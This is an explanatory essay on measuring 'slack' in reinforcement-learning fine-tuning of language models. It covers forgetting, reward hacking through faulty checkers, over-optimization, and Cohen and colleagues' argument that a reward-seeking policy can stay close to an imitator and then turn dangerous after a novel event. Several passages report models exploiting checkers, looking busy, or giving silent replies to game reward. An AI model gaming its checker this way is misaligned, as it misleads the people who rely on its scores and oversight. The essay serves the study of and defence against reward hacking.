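The bracket measures success above the threshold, and the other two terms measure changes among the right answers and among the wrong ones. In this example, the extra five percentage points of success account for only 0.51 bits. The remaining 13.97 bits come from changes in which right and wrong answers the model writes. Most of those bits probably come from the right answers, because the model now fails so rarely that the divergence among its wrong answers would have to be 20 bits to add one bit to the total.

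These changes are not necessarily bad. A model acquires slack when it starts writing shorter, clearer proofs, just as it does when it switches to French.

Let π* be the ideal policy, the one that reaches the threshold with the smallest divergence. If a policy π succeeds at exactly the threshold rate, its slack equals D(π‖π*), by the Pythagorean theorem for KL divergence. If π succeeds more often than that, its slack is larger than D(π‖π*). So π* is the only policy that meets the threshold with zero slack.

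### Negative slack and mismatched terms

The required optimization is a minimum, so a policy that reaches the threshold cannot have negative slack. Negative slack means that the policy falls short of the threshold or that the applied or required optimization was measured wrongly. For example, a model that solves the problem in 50% of attempts and has changed in no other way diverges by 2.33 bits, so its slack is −3.18 bits. If it has also switched to French, its slack is +6.82 bits, although it still fails half the time. Positive slack therefore doesn't show that a policy reaches the threshold, and the success rate has to be checked separately.

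Optimization applied and optimization required must be measured against the same reference policy. Suppose a better prompt raises the original model's success rate to 10%, which lowers the required optimization to 2.54 bits. Subtracting that figure from a divergence measured against the model without the prompt overstates the slack by 2.97 bits.

Applied and required optimization must also use the same direction of the divergence. For the mathematics problem, the required optimization is 5.51 bits with the new policy first and 3.21 bits with the reference first. Measuring the applied optimization with the new policy first and the required optimization with the reference first would give the ideal policy 2.30 bits of slack, when its true slack is zero.

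Slack also depends on the level of description, which is easier to overlook. Song and Zhu used a parser to sort an agent's responses into 8 or 12 states, such as which test to run next, and measured the divergence between distributions over those states. This made the divergence easy to estimate from 4,096 samples per state, but it ignored differences in wording between responses that led to the same state. If the only states are "right" and "wrong", D_right and D_wrong are zero, and slack comes only from success above the threshold. Anyone who reports slack therefore has to say which differences in behaviour the measurement can detect.

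Training logs often give the divergence per token, which one has to multiply by the length of the answer before subtracting the requirement.

For tasks that involve luck, the requirement must be the minimum divergence over policies the agent can carry out. With the two slot-machine arms, a 50.5% threshold requires one bit, but the pass-or-fail formula would wrongly count nearly all of that bit as slack.

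### RL's Razor

If two training methods reach the same success rate on a task, the optimization required is the same, so any difference in the optimization they apply is a difference in slack. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in this way to investigate why models forget old skills when they learn new ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning used right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty, while the supervised models imitated solutions from elsewhere, such as DeepSeek R1's for mathematics. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs between learning the new skill and keeping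 older ones. They tested the language models' older skills on six unrelated benchmarks.

With reinforcement learning, scores on the older skills hardly fell as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task, but scores on the older skills fell much more. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the older skills. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry questions.

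Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. They needed a task small enough that they could train a network on it to completion hundreds of times, so they built ParityMNIST. A small network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for an image of a 6. They first trained the network on both this task and recognising items of clothing, then trained it further on parity alone. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothing.

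One supervised version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labeled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. The initial training had used all five correct labels equally often, so we can estimate each version's slack at 100% accuracy. Always answering 0 for even digits adds log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, to the minimum. Choosing evenly between 0 and 4 adds 1.32 bits, and keeping all five labels in their original proportions adds none.

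Shenfeld and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train a network on that last kind of label, which they call the oracle distribution. It is meant to reach 100% accuracy with the least possible divergence from the original network. The network trained on it forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. These two results are good evidence that forgetting depends on the distribution a network learns rather than the method used to train it.

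Across all the methods, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the divergence on the new task, and a quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96. The size of the change in the network's weights predicted forgetting much less accurately, with an R² of at most 0.58. For the language models, the fit to divergence had an R² of 0.71.

The paper does not use the same direction of divergence throughout:

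| Part of the paper | Order of the divergence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fits of forgetting | D(π₀‖π), reference first | R² of 0.96 for ParityMNIST and 0.71 for language models |
| Alternative fit for ParityMNIST | D(π‖π₀), new policy first | R² of 0.93 |
| Theorem about reinforcement learning | D(π‖π₀), new policy first | Under certain conditions, training finds the smallest change that always succeeds |
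| Written definition of the oracle | D(π₀‖π), reference first | Infinite at 100% accuracy if the original network ever errs |

So the law of forgetting uses the opposite order from required optimization, though for ParityMNIST the order used for required optimization predicts forgetting almost as well. The definition of the oracle cannot work as written. If the original network gives any wrong label some probability, every perfectly accurate policy has infinite divergence in the opposite order, so there is no smallest one. Shenfeld and colleagues presumably removed the wrong labels and rescaled the right ones, which is the smallest change in the order used for required optimization. It is also the limit of the smallest changes in the opposite order as the threshold approaches 100%, so the mistake probably didn't affect the experiment.

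The law relates forgetting to applied optimization, not to slack. A policy with no slack still diverges from the reference, so the fitted curve predicts some forgetting for it. But at equal success on the new task, the method with less slack caused less forgetting, which is the best evidence so far that slack measures something people care about.

Later work found a weaker relationship. In larger language-model experiments, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between D(π₀‖π) and the drop on other tasks. It also reports cases where a larger divergence came with less forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) starts from the observation that divergence in outputs does not fully predict forgetting, and reports that supervised fine-tuning damaged more of the internal circuits behind a model's older skills.

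We should expect exceptions because the divergence is measured on mathematics prompts, while forgetting happens on other prompts. A model could have no slack on the mathematics problem and still have become much worse at translation. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that uses the divergence on the earlier task's own prompts. Penalizing divergence on the new task's prompts can prevent forgetting only if they are similar enough to the earlier task's prompts.

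### Honest successes and exploits

Slack might also seem to measure how much room a policy has to exploit a faulty checker. An exploit is an answer that the checker accepts but that doesn't do what the task intends, such as a program that passes the available tests by recognising them. A policy with zero slack keeps the accepted answers in the same proportions as the reference, so exploits make up the same share of them.

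That can be good or bad, depending on the reference. The table compares two reference policies that each solve a problem honestly in 1% of attempts.

| | Exploits rare | Exploits common |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits under the reference | 0.05% | 5% |
| Bits required for a 90% pass rate | 5.45 | 3.19 |
| Honest successes at zero slack | 85.7% | 15% |
| Exploits at zero slack | 4.3% | 75% |

Where exploits are rare, their frequency rises 86-fold but only to about 4.3% of attempts. Where they are common, five in six passes are exploits both before and after optimization. In the second case, the policy reaches its 90% pass rate with no slack, but it solves the problem without an exploit in only 15% of attempts.

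In the case with common exploits, a policy that passes 90% of the time without ever exploiting the checker has a divergence of 5.52 bits from the reference. It has 2.33 bits of slack, all of it from replacing exploits with honest answers. Training the model to reduce slack would push it back towards the exploits.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests separating faults that a model starts with from faults that optimization amplifies by taking the gap between the proxy score and true performance after training and subtracting the gap before training. With common exploits, the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 75, an increase of 70 points. Optimization without slack can therefore greatly amplify an existing fault, even though it leaves the mix of accepted answers unchanged.

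### How training changes the mix

Real training doesn't keep the mix fixed. Consider a policy with three possible answers, one honest, one exploiting and one wrong, and an adjustable score for each. The probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, as in a language model's choice of the next token. If training follows the exact gradient of the pass rate, the log-odds of exploiting instead of answering honestly change at the rate

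(1 − pass rate) · (probability of exploit − probability of honest answer)

A small amount of slack can accompany a large change in honesty in either direction, because training favors whichever kind of accepted answer is already more common. Starting from 1% honest answers and 5% exploits, training reaches a 90% pass rate with 0.15 bits of slack and only 1.9% honest answers, compared with 15% at zero slack. Starting from 1% honest answers and 0.05% exploits, the same training has about 0.05 bits of slack, and exploits make up 0.16% of attempts, compared with 4.3% at zero slack.

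This example also limits what we can conclude from the theorem in *RL's Razor*. The theorem treats each update as imitation of the policy's current successes, and its conclusion that the policy ends at the smallest change requires that imitation to be exact or nearly exact. Ordinary small gradient steps don't meet that condition. They favour nearby policies but can still drift away from the nearest one.

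Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition under which exploits make up a growing share of the accepted answers. Exploits influence the update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so a large share tends to grow. Because all the answers depend on the same parameters, an update that favours honest answers over rejected ones may also favour exploits even more. This second effect can instead work against exploits and outweigh the first. In the three-answer example, the condition reduces to exploits making up more than half of the accepted answers.

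The experiment used a small language model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits correct and the rest wrong. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

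If the model begins with exactly that mixture, the smallest change that reaches the same acceptance rate takes 0.69 bits and makes about half of all answers correct. The shift from honest answers to exploits adds 0.84 bits of slack, which would be undetectable among the tens or hundreds of bits that changes in wording can add to a long answer.

Moya and colleagues also prove that if the checker is the only source of information about correctness, nothing recorded during training can reveal the exploits, because the record would be the same whether every accepted answer was honest or many were exploits. This holds even if the record includes the policy's probabilities at every step, which are all one needs to calculate slack. Slack measured against the checker therefore can't distinguish an honest policy from an exploiting one. Audits can distinguish them because they add information about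 which accepted answers are right. When Moya and colleagues audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct each update, the model reached 95.2% correctness.

### How likely a bad event can become

Applied optimization does give a general guarantee. Suppose the reference produces some bad outcome with probability b₀, and a new policy produces it with probability b. Reducing all behaviour to "bad outcome" or "no bad outcome" can only lose divergence, so

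d(b‖b₀) ≤ applied optimization

This gives the highest probability that the bad outcome can have:

| Applied optimization (bits) | Once in a million under the reference | Once in a billion under the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| 5.51 | 32% | 21% |
| 10 | 55% | 37% |
| 20 | 100% | 70% |

The limits are loose, and they apply to any bad outcome, including ones unrelated to the task. Even one bit can raise an event's probability from one in a million to 7%.

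Slack alone gives no such limit, because the required optimization may itself make the bad outcome likely. Suppose the reference passes a test once in a million attempts, and half of those passes use an exploit. Reaching a 90% pass rate requires 17.47 bits of optimization. A policy with zero slack then uses the exploit in 45% of attempts, up from one in two million for the reference. If the reference instead passes half the time, a 100% threshold requires 1 bit, and a policy with zero slack at most doubles the probability of any outcome.

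If we also know how much optimization the task requires, we can use slack to set a tighter limit on the probability of a rare outcome. The ideal policy for the mathematics problem makes no answer more than 90 times as likely, so it raises the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to at most 9 in 100,000. A policy that meets the threshold diverges from this ideal policy by no more than its slack. With one bit of slack, it can raise that probability to about 11%, compared with 37% if we know only that it applied 6.51 bits of optimization.

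By the same reasoning, slack is most useful as a safety measure when exploits are much rarer than honest successes. If honest successes start at 1% of answers and exploits at 0.05%, a policy that passes 90% of the time by exploiting alone needs 3.95 bits of slack. A policy with the same pass rate but only one bit of slack can get at most 47% of its passes from exploits. Low slack is therefore somewhat reassuring, provided someone has measured how common exploits were to begin with. High slack shows only that a worse policy is possible. The model in the opening example has 14.5 bits of slack, which is more than enough for it to exploit the checker every time, but all of that slack may come from a new style of proof.

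### Training past the point of need

Slack could still be a useful warning sign in practice. Early in training, a model may gain most of its reward by getting better at the task. Once it has made the easy improvements, more of the remaining reward may come from errors in the proxy. If developers keep training after the model is good enough, they add slack when further optimization is most likely to find exploits.

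The history of over-optimization fits this picture. Gao and colleagues fitted the rise and fall of the true score under reinforcement learning with

true score = d(α − β log d)

where d is again the square root of the divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted methods such as DPO, which train a model directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements of the answers stood in for the true score there.

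More recent experiments show similar declines. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning brought the proxy reward close to 0.9 within about 50 steps, while the true reward improved early and then collapsed with longer training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose accuracy on unseen questions fell from an average of about 26.8% around step 500 to 19.9% around step 1,000, while its training score kept rising. The agent had learned to look busy and to format its answers well. Allowing longer answers didn't help, because the decline came from how the reward was structured.

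Coding agents can show the same pattern when they spend more steps searching for a higher-scoring program, even though their weights don't change. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between success on the proxy and on the real task grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The paper attributes this growth to the search making most of its legitimate gains early and then increasingly selecting programs that exploit the proxy.

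*Countdown-Code* (2026) comes closest to showing that models begin exploiting the reward when they stop improving at the actual task. Some models turned to exploits after their true reward had levelled off, but others abandoned correct solutions they were already producing. Most models without earlier exposure to exploits never began using them and improved at the actual task despite the imperfect reward.

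These experiments measure training steps, search steps or total divergence. They show that more optimization can do harm, but not that the harm begins as soon as a policy has slack. Suppose the true score peaks at a divergence of 10 bits. A policy with 4 bits of slack has a total divergence of 7 bits if the task requires 3, which is short of the peak, and 13 bits if the task requires 9, which is past it. Lowering the success threshold can also increase a policy's slack without changing its behaviour.

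Several results suggest that the danger point depends on the total divergence and the proxy's quality. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a better score and gained less, so it would have required less optimization to reach a fixed target score. Yet the true score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. They also found that a KL penalty worked like stopping early, because the true score at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The useful divergence budget that Aouad and colleagues derive depends on the amount of preference data behind the proxy, not on the task, so a hard enough task can require more divergence than the budget allows even at zero slack.

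Total divergence is also an incomplete guide to a model's quality. Offline preference training usually keeps the policy close to a fixed reference. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) instead moved the reference towards the current policy during training. At equal divergence from the original reference, these models scored higher on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness than models trained with a fixed reference. For the same requirement, policies at equal divergence from the original reference have equal slack, so slack couldn't have distinguished the better models from the worse ones.

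The direction of the changes seems to matter more. *Directional Alignment* restricted each update to a few directions its method treats as trustworthy. With five such directions, the true reward was still 0.529 after two passes through the data, close to the highest value any version reached (0.541). *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a plainer counterexample, in which doubling training from 400 to 800 steps on an easy set of coding problems did not increase exploitation.

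The starting policy alone doesn't determine how soon exploits become dominant in training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems whose checkers had known loopholes, and noted the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were exploits. A model that exploited the checker more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point. Models with identical starting policies also reached it at very different times when the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem changed. Putting easy problems before hard ones made exploitation worse, even though required optimization is the same for every order. By simulating different orders in advance, Deng and colleagues found one that let training run almost twice as long before exploits became dominant.

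It is therefore sensible to treat slack as a reason to look more closely. If a model's divergence keeps growing after it passes the threshold, developers can compare samples from before and after that point, or audit some of the answers that the checker accepts. The warning will often be false, because harmless changes in wording also add slack. It can also fail to appear, for example when exploits were common from the start.

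### Bad policies close to a good reference

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping the applied optimization small can fail to prevent these problems when the reference is a model trained to imitate people. Such a model only approximates the people it learned from, so a policy close to the model can still be very far from the people.

A policy can be close to the imitator without being close to anyone the developers trust. Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in 1,000 because it can't rule the action out. A policy that matches the imitator exactly also takes the action once in 1,000 attempts, so it has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

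Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument goes as follows:

1. Choose an event that has never happened, and take any explanation that fits the people's past behaviour.
2. Write a modified explanation that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts the actions of an agent that pursues its reward almost perfectly.
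3. The modified program is only slightly longer. It needs a description of the event, a description of the reward, a target for how much reward to achieve and a short search procedure. Call the extra length Δ bits.
4. Because the event has never happened, no past data count against the modified explanation. The imitator must give it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
5. Once the event happens, the reward-seeking policy diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits.

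This limit covers the agent's whole remaining lifetime, however long that is. More training data helps only by including simple events that had never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the supply of such events runs out extraordinarily slowly. If pursuing the reward almost perfectly would be dangerous, a policy can wait for something new to happen and then become dangerous while its total divergence stays small. This policy may also have little or no slack if the task requires a reward that only such a policy can earn.

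Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. A model playing a teacher talked to a simulated student and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Training capped the teacher's total divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats (14.4 or 28.9 bits) per conversation.

With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student answered with silence. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, when the base model still gave silence a low probability. Once the pattern was established, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. The teacher with 10 nats did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared the conversations, it preferred the base model to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time, and to the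 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, even though their divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence. They also point out that a budget of 10 nats is enough to make a model always show a behaviour that the base model shows in one of every 22,026 conversations. They doubt that even one in 22,026 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence.

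The experiment has limits. Mixtral is not an ideal imitator, and Cohen and colleagues say that silence happened to be simple, but the best policy for a reward is not always simple. They also discarded one of the seven trained teachers because it had learned too little. The experiment produced an unhelpful teacher, a much milder failure than the catastrophes the theorem allows.

They still consider KL divergence a better constraint than the obvious alternatives, since any finite limit on it rules out actions the reference policy never takes. If developers instead limit the total variation distance, which adds up the absolute changes in probability, the best policy raises the probability of only the highest-reward actions. When the reward is faulty, those may be the worst actions, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

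Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference. A "pessimistic" imitator assigns each action the lowest probability that it has under any still-plausible explanation of the people's behaviour. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remainder. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given divergence of this imitator is within the same divergence of the people. An action that the people would never take then has probability zero under the imitator, and no finite amount of slack can make it possible. They left open how to approximate such an imitator with a real language model.
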